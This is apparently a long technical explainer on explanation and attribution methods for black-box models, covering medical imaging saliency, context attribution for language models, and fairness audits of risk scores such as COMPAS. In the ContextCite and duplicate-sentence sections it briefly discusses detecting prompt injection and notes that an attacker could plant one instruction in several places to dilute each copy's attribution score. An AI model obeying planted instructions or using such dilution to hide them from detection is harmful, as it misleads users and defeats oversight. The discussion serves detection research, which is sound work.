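The 96.7% improvement in intersection over union, a stricter measure of overlap, also has a problem. For any two outlines, intersection over union equals Dice/(2 − Dice), and its average over images must be at least the value this formula gives for the average Dice. Whole-image occlusion has an average Dice of 0.6825, so its average intersection over union must be at least 0.518, but the reported figure is 0.496.

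Neither definition of Dice shows whether a map found the pixels that MedSAM relied on. Alzubaidi and colleagues ran no deletion test and asked no clinicians to judge the maps. Their results support a gain in speed and possibly in agreement with expert outlines, but not in fidelity to the model.

RISE produced maps that were darkest on the organ and brighter towards the background, with or without the region of interest. Alzubaidi and colleagues infer that MedSAM relies more on an organ's surroundings and boundary than on its interior. That may be true, but the map could also be inverted. RISE averages outputs, so it needs an output that is high when the segmentation stays accurate. If Dice is 0.9 with the organ visible and 0.3 with it hidden, averaging Dice gives the organ 0.9 and an irrelevant background pixel 0.6. Averaging the drop in Dice instead gives the organ 0.1 and the background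 0.4, which reverses the map. Alzubaidi and colleagues use the change in Dice for occlusion, and would get this reversal if they also used it for RISE. Covering the organ's interior and its surroundings separately, and comparing how much each worsens the segmentation, would help show which explanation is right.

### A linear model that uses only the tumour

*Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Image Classification Problems* (Pintelas, Liaskos and colleagues, 2020) also starts from a region, but uses it to build a readable classifier. The task was to distinguish glioma, a usually malignant brain tumour, from two other types that are usually benign. The data were 3,064 MRI slices in which experts had outlined the tumour.

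From the pixels inside each outline, their software computes 234 features, of which 194 describe texture and 40 describe shape. Many of the texture features come from a table of how often a pixel of one grey level lies next to a pixel of another. In a smooth tumour, most neighbours have similar levels. A logistic regression then computes

G = a₀ + Σ a_j x_j

where x_j is the value of feature j and a_j is its weight. The sign of G decides the class.

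This model classified 94% of the slices correctly, as many as the best neural network trained on the same features. Other teams had reached about 99% with convolutional networks on the raw images. Pintelas and colleagues compare their model's accuracy with that of black boxes, but they don't query any black box to build an explanation. The explanation is intrinsic, meaning it comes from the model that makes the decision, so its fidelity doesn't depend on a surrogate.

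For each image, the framework reports the features with the largest weights and the value at which each would change the prediction:

x_k(critical) = −(a₀ + Σ a_j x_j) / a_k

The sum leaves out feature k. Suppose a simplified model has G = −6 + 0.002 × size + 0.1 × brightness, and a positive G means glioma. A tumour of 1,500 pixels with a brightness of 20 has G = −1, so the prediction is "not glioma". At that brightness, G reaches zero at the critical size of (6 − 2)/0.002, or 2,000 pixels. A doctor can read this to mean that a tumour above 2,000 pixels with the same brightness would count as glioma.

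The full model is harder to read. Its texture features are often different summaries of the same table of grey levels, so one can rarely change while the other 233 stay fixed. The critical value may then describe a tumour that couldn't exist. The rule for choosing important features also depends only on the weights, so it selects the same features for every patient. Pintelas and colleagues wanted the features that determine the individual prediction. They concede that some features make sense only to image analysts, but found that removing any of them reduced performance. Rahman and colleagues warn more generally that a linear model with many heavily engineered features may not be readable in practice.

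The region does give this framework one clear advantage, because the logistic regression never receives evidence from outside the tumour. When a black box uses the whole scan, confining the explanation to the tumour only hides any outside evidence. This matters for these data because Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, cite earlier work that predicted tumour type in the same dataset from information outside the tumour, including the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy. Some of this information could still reach the logistic regression through the tumour's outline, since a tumour's size in pixels depends on which slice someone chose.

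The disadvantage is that someone has to outline the tumour before the model can classify it. The 94% may also be too high. The slices come from 233 patients, about 13 slices each, and Pintelas and colleagues don't say whether they kept each patient's slices together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, the model was tested on tumours it had already seen in other slices during training.

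### When the right explanation looks wrong

For the classifier that adds 0.6 for a scanner mark and 0.2 for a tumour, a correct map would be brightest over the mark in the corner of the scan. It would overlap poorly with the tumour, and a radiologist would probably think it had failed. But the hospital could use it to discover that the classifier relies on the mark, which it could not learn from a better-looking map centred on the tumour.

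Innani, You and colleagues (2026) name the two properties in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and causability if an expert finds it clinically meaningful. They argue that clinical trust requires both. The map of the scanner mark has causal validity but not causability, which is a reason to distrust the classifier but not the map.

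Akter and colleagues show that the two can differ. They trained one network normally and another with an extra reward for producing consistent heat maps when an image is flipped or cropped. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either network. The maps came from Grad-CAM, but the same measures apply to maps from black-box methods.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
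| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Maps with the brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total importance inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole superpixels (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Agreement with the outlines clearly improved. Of the three measures of fidelity to the model, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, but fewer than 13% of the maps had their brightest pixel inside the tumour. This doesn't prove that the networks used evidence outside the tumour, because the maps could be wrong. The study covers one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, but a single case is enough to show that better overlap doesn't guarantee better fidelity.

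Fidelity tests have their own weakness, because their results can depend on what replaces the deleted parts of an image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this with a breast MRI classifier in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They deleted patches in the order given by several explanation methods and by a random ranking. When they replaced patches with a black value darker than anything in the test scans, the random ranking scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, where lower is better. The black patches did so much damage that the deletion order hardly mattered. When they used each scan's own lowest intensity instead, the random ranking scored 0.476 and the best method 0.323.

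Poolpol and colleagues prefer a third option, which blocks the patches inside the network's attention mechanism. This gave 0.512 and 0.336, but it requires access to the network's internals. On these figures, using the lowest intensity in the scan is a reasonable substitute. The classifier was only 57% accurate on a hard three-way task, so a stronger model might give different results.

Overlap with an expert's outline also has to be compared with chance. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests medical vision-language models on chest X-rays and checks whether each map overlaps the marked abnormality more than it overlaps shifted, distant and randomly sized boxes. A separate test covers 256 image patches one at a time to see which affect the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one part of the audit, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all of it.

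### Validating a map before clinical use

When a vendor doesn't give access to a model's internals, Innani and colleagues recommend using LIME or RISE and then testing whether the highlighted regions influence the output. For this test, they suggest blurring the regions, filling them with neighbouring tissue or changing their colour slightly, because solid colours create unrealistic tissue. Blurring and filling have the same weaknesses here as with ordinary photographs. Repeating the test with two kinds of replacement would show how much the result depends on the choice.

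Innani and colleagues also recommend insertion and deletion curves, or ROAR, which retrains the model after removing the supposedly important pixels. Usually only a model's owner can retrain it. They treat experts' outlines as a separate check and advise reporting at least one gradient-based and one removal-based method, along with any disagreement between the two. An outsider can compare two removal-based methods instead, but if both are confined to the same region, their agreement gives no information about the rest of the scan.

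Rahman and colleagues reviewed 409 neuroimaging studies and found that many supported their explanations with intuition, hypotheses or earlier findings. This invites confirmation bias, because a researcher who expects Alzheimer's disease to affect the hippocampus will readily accept a map that highlights it, even if the model used something else. Only one study checked its explanations against both neuropathological findings and the judgement of neurologists.

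They advise testing models on data from several hospitals and on inputs unlike the training data, to expose shortcuts such as the scanner mark. They also consider current explanation methods more useful for finding faults in a model than for justifying one patient's diagnosis. Opinions differ on whether clinical tools need explanations. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which classed explainability as recommended for AI-based biomarkers, but performance and generalisability as essential.

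A hospital that suspects the model relies on the scanner mark can test this using only queries. It can erase the mark from scans that have it, paste it onto scans that don't, and compare the scores before and after. In the example, each change would move the score by 0.6, regardless of what the heat map showed.

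## How ContextCite traces a language model's answer to its sources

A language model accepts text of any length, so an analyst can delete a sentence without needing a baseline to replace it. This is useful when a model answers a question using supplied text, such as articles found by a search engine, and the user wants to know which sentences led to the answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution. It distinguishes sentences that caused an answer from sentences that support it. Chatbots' citations are usually meant to show support. The difference matters most when an answer is wrong. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence caused the answer without supporting it, and a user needs to see it to find the mistake. If the model answered from what it learned in training, no sentence should get much weight, even if one agrees with the answer.

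### From deleted sentences to weights

ContextCite resembles LIME, with sentences as the features. The language model is the black box, and the readable part is a linear model with one weight per sentence. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences and draw random masks, each keeping a sentence with probability one half.
2. For each mask, delete the removed sentences and query the language model for the probability p of its original answer.
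3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds with the lasso, which LIME uses to select features.
5. Read each coefficient as the contribution of its sentence.

In step 2, the model processes the shortened text followed by the original answer instead of writing a new answer. It returns the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it, and the product of these probabilities is p. To explain one sentence of a long answer, the analyst multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens, so the same queries can be reused for every sentence.

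Suppose a traveller asks when and where to catch the last ferry on Sunday, and supplies four sentences:

1. The last Sunday ferry leaves at 6 pm.
2. All ferries leave from Norvik pier.
3. The crossing takes 40 minutes.
4. The café on board serves soup.

The model answers "At 6 pm from Norvik pier". Say the log-odds of this answer are −4 with no sentences. Sentence 1 adds 4, sentence 2 adds 3, sentence 3 adds 0.1 and sentence 4 adds nothing. With the last two sentences deleted, the queries give these results:

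| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.95 |

Sentence 1 raises the probability by 0.48 on its own and by 0.68 alongside sentence 2, but it raises the log-odds by 4 in both cases. A linear model can therefore fit the log-odds exactly here, but not the probabilities.

In a common form, the lasso minimises

(1/2n) Σ (y_i − b − w · v_i)² + λ Σ |w_j|

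where n is the number of masks, y_i is the log-odds for mask v_i, b is a constant and w is the list of weights. Ordinary least squares on all 16 masks gives weights of 4, 3, 0.1 and 0. The penalty moves each of them towards zero by 4λ and stops at zero, so λ = 0.05 gives 3.8, 2.8, 0 and 0. The two large weights shrink slightly, and the negligible sentence drops out.

Dropping weak sentences matters more when the text is long. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about Antarctica came with 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 masks. Least squares would have 99 unknowns and 32 equations, so infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly. The lasso can still find a good solution because two sentences had nearly all the influence on the answer. In their other examples, too, few sentences changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two when deleted.

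### The tests of 2024

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two datasets contain questions about Wikipedia text, and the third contains news articles to summarize. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured the rank correlation between the actual effects of random deletions and the effects predicted from the weights.

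With 32 queries per example, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives: deleting one sentence at a time, the model's attention weights, gradients, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the answer. Its results improved further with 64, 128 and 256 queries. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so it may be unreliable on models where it hasn't been tested. The rank correlation somewhat favours ContextCite because both the test and ContextCite's training delete random sets of sentences.

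The ContextCite paper also tests three uses of the method. Llama was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-scoring sentences instead of the whole text. It also answered questions more accurately when given only those sentences. The third use was detecting prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in the text hijack the answer. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

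### When the interface returns only text

ContextCite needs an interface that returns the probability of an answer the analyst supplies, but many commercial models return only the text they write. Neither kind of access exposes the model's internals, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) calls access to probabilities "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for access to text alone.

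With text-only access, the analyst must have the model write a new answer for every mask and then score how much of the original answer it preserves. In their adaptation of LIME, Rezaee and colleagues use BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. They chose not to compare one summary vector per text because they planned to use that measure in their evaluation, and using it for both would have given LIME an unfair advantage.

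This substitute adds two kinds of error. The first comes from the score, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. "At 7 pm from Norvik pier" shares nearly all its words with the correct answer but would make the traveller miss the ferry. Rezaee and colleagues point out that probabilities have the opposite weakness, because they fall when the model would express the same fact in other words.

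The second error is random variation, since a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the analyst scores each new answer 1 if it contains the departure time and 0 if it doesn't, and that for a typical mask half the answers contain it. The score of a single answer then has a standard deviation of 0.5. A sentence's weight is roughly the average score over the masks that keep it minus the average over those that remove it, so its standard error over n masks is 2 × 0.5/√n. That is 0.18 for 32 masks and 0.03 for 1,000. Always choosing the most likely word removes this variation but also hides gradual effects. For example, a deletion that lowers the probability of "6 pm" from 0.95 to 0.6 wouldn't change the text.

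### Energy-based surrogates

Explaining many answers takes a lot of computation when each explanation needs a thousand queries. ESCI, a method by Rezaee and colleagues, instead trains a surrogate once and then explains new answers without querying the language model. It has two parts.

The first is an energy-based model, a network that gives each pair of prompt and response a number, its energy. Low energy means that the two fit together. It trains on 20,000 prompts and the language model's responses to them, with the loss

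L = −log [ h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′)) ], where h = exp(−energy/0.1)

Here (x, y) is a real pair, and the sum runs over false pairs. Some false pairs contain a response written by a person or another model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others join part of a prompt to part of an unrelated response, which teaches it which sentences belong together. If the real pair has energy 0.2 and the only false pair has energy 0.4, the loss is 0.13. If their energies were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

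The second part, the interpreter, is a similar network with a smaller task. It takes a prompt, a response and the response sentence to explain, and gives each prompt sentence a score between 0 and 1. Training rewards it when the selected prompt sentences have low energy with that response sentence and the remaining ones have high energy, and penalises it for selecting many sentences.

Training an energy model on the style examples alone wasn't enough to reliably distinguish a true source from a prompt sentence merely on the same topic. In a test with 500 such pairs, the model ranked the true source higher 57% of the time after style training alone and 95% of the time after both kinds of training.

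ESCI is a hybrid in a weaker sense than ContextCite, because both of its networks are opaque and only its list of scores is readable. It also explains an answer without deleting any text. Its scores reflect which prompt and response sentences tend to go together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe them as observational, not causal.

The ESCI experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-Mini. The GPT-4o-Mini experiment measured plausibility by comparing ESCI's scores with other language models' judgments. The fidelity tests used only Llama and Gemma, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Each model then wrote one new biography from the selected facts alone and another from the remaining facts. A separate network estimated how strongly each new biography still implied the original sentence. If the selection is good, the biography written from the selected facts should score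 high and the other should score low.

| Method | Llama: kept | Llama: removed | Llama: gap | Gemma: kept | Gemma: removed | Gemma: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.839 | 0.589 | 0.250 |
| Matching words | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.782 | 0.602 | 0.180 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.714 | 0.425 | 0.289 |
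| Random selection | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | 0.531 | 0.814 | −0.283 |

LIME had a larger gap than ESCI for both models. On Llama, its lead was much wider on two other measures, with 0.301 to 0.023 for similarity in meaning and 0.421 to 0.124 for the original sentence's likelihood. The table shows that ESCI did not do better than Gemma's own explanations, although Rezaee and colleagues write that it did better than the models' own explanations. A version of LIME with access to probabilities reached a gap of 0.149 on Llama, so restricting LIME to text reduced its performance fairly little on this task at 1,000 queries per prompt.

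The Gemma figures are also questionable because, for ESCI, LIME and word matching, each equals the corresponding Llama figure plus a constant (0.180 for kept facts and 0.060 for removed ones). Separate measurements on two models are very unlikely to differ by the same amount to three decimal places, so the Gemma results need replication before anyone relies on them.

ESCI's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. Training takes 20,000 queries, as many as LIME uses for 20 prompts at 1,000 queries each, and later explanations need none. The break-even point depends on how many queries LIME needs per prompt. If 256 were enough, it would be about 78 prompts, and with 32 it would be 625. Rezaee and colleagues also note that their trained surrogates are specific to one task, so a new kind of prompt may require training again.

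### Estimating every leave-one-out effect

A simpler measure than a ContextCite weight is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the answer's log-probability after deleting only one piece of text. Computing it for every token in a 50,000-token prompt takes 50,000 queries.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that far fewer model calls can be enough. But the calls must return gradients and higher derivatives, and the method requires control over the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. An analyst who can only send queries therefore can't use it.

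Each token has a weight w_i that runs from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed), and φ(w) is the answer's log-probability. One gradient computation at w = 0 gives the slope of φ with respect to every weight. But these slopes alone can be misleading. For example, if the log-probability falls by 5w_i² as w_i increases, the slope at 0 is zero, but removing the token lowers the log-probability by 5.

The higher terms of φ's Taylor series correct for this curvature, but there are too many to compute one by one. The second-order terms form a table A with n² entries for n tokens, and only the diagonal entries A_ii affect leave-one-out values. To estimate them, the algorithm varies all of φ's inputs together in a random direction g. The derivatives along g give the product Ag, and multiplying its i-th entry by the complex conjugate of g_i gives A_ii on average, because the cross terms cancel. The algorithm combines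 many of these random measurements, called sketches, and treats the higher orders in the same way. It then computes exact values for the tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

The guarantee requires a condition called stability:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

T⁽ʳ⁾ holds all the Taylor terms of order r, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares. With B = 4, the limit on that size shrinks by a factor of four at each order. If α(4) is finite, all the estimates are within ε · α(4) of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of calls is at most proportional to

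min{ n, (√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε }

The second quantity doesn't depend on n, so if α(4) doesn't grow with the prompt's length, the number of calls needed for a fixed accuracy eventually stops increasing as the prompt gets longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed δ, no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

That constant is large in the proof. For ε = 1/16 and δ = 0.01, the stated settings require about 19,500 calls, so the method would save calls only on prompts with more parts than that. The constants may well be loose. The experiment used eight sketches, but it tested only one prompt of 12 paragraphs, and Liaw and colleagues say that deleting each paragraph in turn may be faster for a prompt like that. On Llama-3.2-1B, the Taylor terms shrank over the four orders they measured, after they set aside the paragraph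 that contained the answer. This is consistent with stability but doesn't establish it for larger models or other prompts.

### When two sentences repeat each other

Even exact leave-one-out effects can fail to reveal the source of an answer, just as occlusion missed the two eyes of a face. Suppose sentence 3 in the ferry text now reads "The Sunday timetable ends with the 6 pm sailing", so that two sentences give the same fact. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer's probability, but deleting both lowers it from 0.95 to 0.27. This case is probably common, because search results often repeat the same fact.

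ContextCite does better here. Sentence 1 adds 4 to the log-odds in the half of the masks that remove sentence 3 and nothing in the other half, so its weight is 2 before the penalty. Sentence 3 also gets 2. But both weights would also be 2 if the answer needed both sentences, for example if one said that the last Sunday ferry is the *Aurora* and the other said that the *Aurora* leaves at 6 pm.

| Sentences 1 and 3 | Leave-one-out effect of each | ContextCite weight of each | Shapley value of each |
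|---|---|---|---|
| either one is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| both are necessary | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If a user found an error in sentence 1 and deleted the sentence, the answer would change in the second case but not in the first. Neither the weights nor the Shapley values distinguish the two cases.

More copies make ContextCite's weights worse. With k sentences that each give the time, a copy matters only when the mask removes all the others, so its weight is 4/2^(k−1). With six copies, each weight is 0.125, and a lasso penalty of λ = 0.05 sets them all to zero. Each copy's Shapley value would still be 4/6, or 0.67. An attacker might plant the same instruction in several places, which could lower the score of every copy.

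An analyst can check a suspected pair of sentences with four queries. She takes the log-odds with both sentences, subtracts the log-odds without the first and the log-odds without the second, and adds the log-odds without either. This gives 3 − 3 − 3 + (−1) = −4 when either sentence is enough, and 3 − (−1) − (−1) + (−1) = 4 when both are necessary. But a text of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so checking them all would take thousands of queries and could still miss larger groups.

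### Finding interactions with SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions between features without listing every combination. It starts from the observation that a language model's output often depends on few interactions, most of them among fewer than five features. In the phrase "never fails to impress", for example, methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, while SPEX reports that the two words are positive together.

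The surrogate is a Fourier series over masks. Write z_j = 1 if the mask keeps sentence j and −1 if it removes it, the same recoding that separates the odd and even parts of a function for Shapley values. The log-odds in the two ferry cases become:

- either one is enough: 0.5 + z₁ + 1.5z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₃
- both are necessary: −1.5 + z₁ + 1.5z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₃

The single-sentence terms are identical, and the sign of z₁z₃ distinguishes the cases. Each series has five non-zero terms of 16 possible terms. With 1,000 features there are 2^1,000 possible terms, and SPEX has to find the few large ones.

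SPEX chooses masks in structured groups. The outputs for one group of 256 masks yield 256 sums, each combining the coefficients of many terms. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient. To identify the term it belongs to, SPEX repeats the group with certain mask entries flipped. The coefficient of z₁z₃, for example, changes sign if the flip affects sentence 1 or sentence 3 but not both. Kang and colleagues choose the flips from an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of sign changes identifies the term even if some outputs are noisy. SPEX then uses the terms it has found to separate the coefficients in the other sums.

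The number of queries is about

C · 2^b · t · log n

With the settings C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, the number of queries is 3,840 × log n. If the logarithm is to base 2, as is usual for such codes, 1,000 features take about 38,000 queries. That is far fewer than the 166 million possible three-way interactions, but about 150 times the largest number of queries tested with ContextCite.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with small models on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured how well each surrogate predicted the output for 10,000 random masks per example. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. On short inputs, methods that list every interaction up to a chosen size were competitive, but the computation they needed grew quickly with length. For a user with a short text and a few suspected duplicates, the four-query check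 takes much less computation than SPEX or the methods that list interactions.

Decision trees offer another way to find the interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor designed to need fewer queries, cites an algorithm that extracts the whole Fourier series of a tree-based model in one pass. An analyst can therefore fit trees to the outputs for a sample of masks and compute the interactions from the trees without further queries. A tree for the ferry text could split on sentence 1, then on sentence 3 where sentence 1 is missing, and its Fourier series would include a z₁z₃ term with the correct negative sign. As with OddSHAP, the result depends on how well the trees fit the black box.

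## How Distill-and-Compare audits a risk score with an additive model

Most of the explanations so far concern one output at a time, but an auditor who suspects that a risk score treats one group more harshly needs a description of the whole score. A global surrogate fitted to the score's outputs over a dataset can provide one. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) calls this approach model distillation. The term also covers an older technique in which a small, fast network learns to copy a large one, though that copy needn't be readable.

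Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that a description of a complex function across all its inputs may have to be as complex as the function itself. Their method generates many local models and keeps a few that together match the black box closely. Five local models were enough for many problems, but a reader has to know which one applies to each person. Distill-and-Compare audits a risk score using one formula for everyone, in which the effect of each feature can follow a curve.

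### One curve per feature

That formula is a generalized additive model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count such models as transparent, along with decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model computes

F(x) = h₀ + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here h₀ is a constant, each h_i is a curve for one feature, and each h_ij is a surface for a chosen pair of features. If the target is a binary outcome, F is its log-odds, and *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) gives the usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−F)). If the target is a number such as a risk score, F is the prediction itself.

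To explain one prediction, a reader finds the person's value on each curve and adds up the heights. An additive surrogate for the bank's loan model might give these terms for the refused applicant:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.90 |
| Income | −0.20 |
| Existing debt | −0.60 |
| Age (23) | −0.05 |
| Years in work (2) | −0.26 |
| Income and debt together | −0.15 |
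| Total | −0.36 |

Her total of −0.36 corresponds to a probability of 0.41, which is her score. If she reduced her debt to a level where both debt terms were zero, the total would be 0.39 and the probability 0.60. These contributions are exact for the additive model, but how well they describe the bank's black box depends on the surrogate's fidelity.

### A mimic model and an outcome model

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, started from a common obstacle. Companies that sell risk scores often don't let outsiders query them freely. An auditor may have only a table of people with some of their features, the scores they received and what happened to them later. The method therefore sends no new queries and works with outputs that the score's users have already obtained:

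1. Fit an additive model, the mimic model, to the risk scores.
2. Fit a second additive model, the outcome model, to the real outcomes, using the same people and features.
3. Subtract the outcome model's curve for each feature from the mimic model's curve.
4. Put error bars on the difference.

Where the difference is positive, the score assigns more risk to that feature value than the outcomes support. Additive models make this subtraction easy, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another that has different splits.

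The two targets also need comparable scales. For the Chicago Police score, actual risk barely changed below a score of 350 and then climbed steeply. Tan and colleagues transformed this score and Lending Club's to make each linear in the log-odds of the outcome. The other two scores they audited were already linear.

For the error bars, they refit both models on many resampled versions of the data. The 95% interval for a difference is

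difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 Cov(mimic, outcome))

If the curves differ by 0.40 at some age, with variances of 0.01 and 0.04 and a covariance of 0.005, the interval is 0.40 ± 0.39 and just excludes zero. Each interval covers one point on a curve, so a curve with fifty points can have a few apparent differences by chance, although Tan and colleagues' variance estimate is conservative.

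### The four audits

Two of the four scores served mainly as checks, because how they worked was partly known. One was a simple formula for estimating the chance that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered these three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

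The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had published 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the eight unused features, which included race and sex, while the outcome model found some signal in them.

Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, rated the loans it financed. For loans from 2007 to 2011, the outcome model showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than later. This interaction was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings slowly.

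COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US criminal justice, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. In this audit, the mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the number of prior offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

- The mimic model gave African Americans more risk, and Caucasians less, than the outcome model did.
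- It gave women more risk and men less.
- It gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk, although the outcome model put risk highest among the young.

The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each kind of mimic model. The last column gives the additive outcome model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who didn't.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest | Outcome AUC |
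|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.74 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.69 |
| Chicago Police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.95 |
| New York weapon score (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The check succeeded in New York, but it was an easy test because even a linear model reproduced that score perfectly. In Chicago, the random forest's smaller error suggests that the score contains interactions that the additive models miss. None of the models reproduced COMPAS well.

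### Testing for features the auditor lacks

An auditor's table may lack features that the score uses. Tan and colleagues test for this by comparing the sizes of the two models' errors for each person. Suppose COMPAS uses a question about employment, unemployment also predicts reoffending, and the table has no employment column. Both models will then tend to make larger errors for the same people, so the sizes of their errors will be positively correlated.

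The 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and did not go above 0.03 for any of the other three scores. More data hardly helped the COMPAS mimic model. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. This suggests that the problem was missing features rather than a shortage of people in the data.

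Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, support that conclusion with the score's documentation. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire variables. Even after adding probation records to ProPublica's data, the researchers had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. The correlation can therefore be as low as about 0.1 even when a large part of the data is missing.

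The test can miss a feature that matters for fairness. If a score penalises people for something that doesn't predict the outcome, leaving that feature out of the data increases the mimic model's errors but not the outcome model's, so the test can fail to detect it. The test can also wrongly indicate a missing feature if both models fail to capture the same interaction.

### Does a gap between the curves show bias?

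The race curves show that COMPAS is biased only if several assumptions hold, and the COMPAS data give reason to doubt all of them.

The audit depends on the mimic model's curves describing the risk score accurately. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give a root-mean-square error of 2.87, so the mimic model's error of 2.01 would mean that it explains only about half of the variance in the scores. Tan and colleagues argue that the agreement on prior offences makes the mimic model more credible. It does support the model's curve for prior offences, but it is weaker evidence for the curve for race.

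The outcome model's curves are uncertain too. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several kinds of additive model to the outcomes in the COMPAS data. A smooth spline model showed a strong effect of race and a tree-based model that favours the most informative features showed almost none, yet their AUCs were nearly equal (0.743 and 0.745). Accuracy is therefore not enough to choose which race curve to subtract. The error bars in Distill-and-Compare reflect resampling of the data, not the choice of fitting algorithm.

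Missing features can create a race gap in the mimic model even if the score ignores race. Suppose a score adds 2 points for unemployment, and half of group A but only a fifth of group B is unemployed. If employment is missing from the table and unrelated to the other features, the mimic model will show a gap of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points between the groups. Comparing it with the outcome model helps, because if unemployment really raises risk by the equivalent of 2 points, both models have the same gap and the difference is zero. If unemployment raises risk by only 1 point, the audit finds that the score gives group A 0.3 points too much relative to group B. That excess is real and falls mostly on group A, but it comes from the score giving unemployment too much weight.

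Rudin and colleagues object on these grounds to every attempt to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's limited features, including one that used an additive model. They instead isolate the effect of age by assuming that other factors can only add to the score. The lowest score at each age then belongs to someone whose score no other factor raised, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone, even when other features are missing from the data.

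On COMPAS's raw scale, this edge falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. The documentation instead describes a straight line. On this curve, age adds the most to the youngest defendants' scores, whereas Tan and colleagues' mimic model gives them low risk. Only 3% of the people in the mimic model's data were between 18 and 20, so its curve is weak evidence for that age group. But outsiders can't verify Rudin and colleagues' assumptions.

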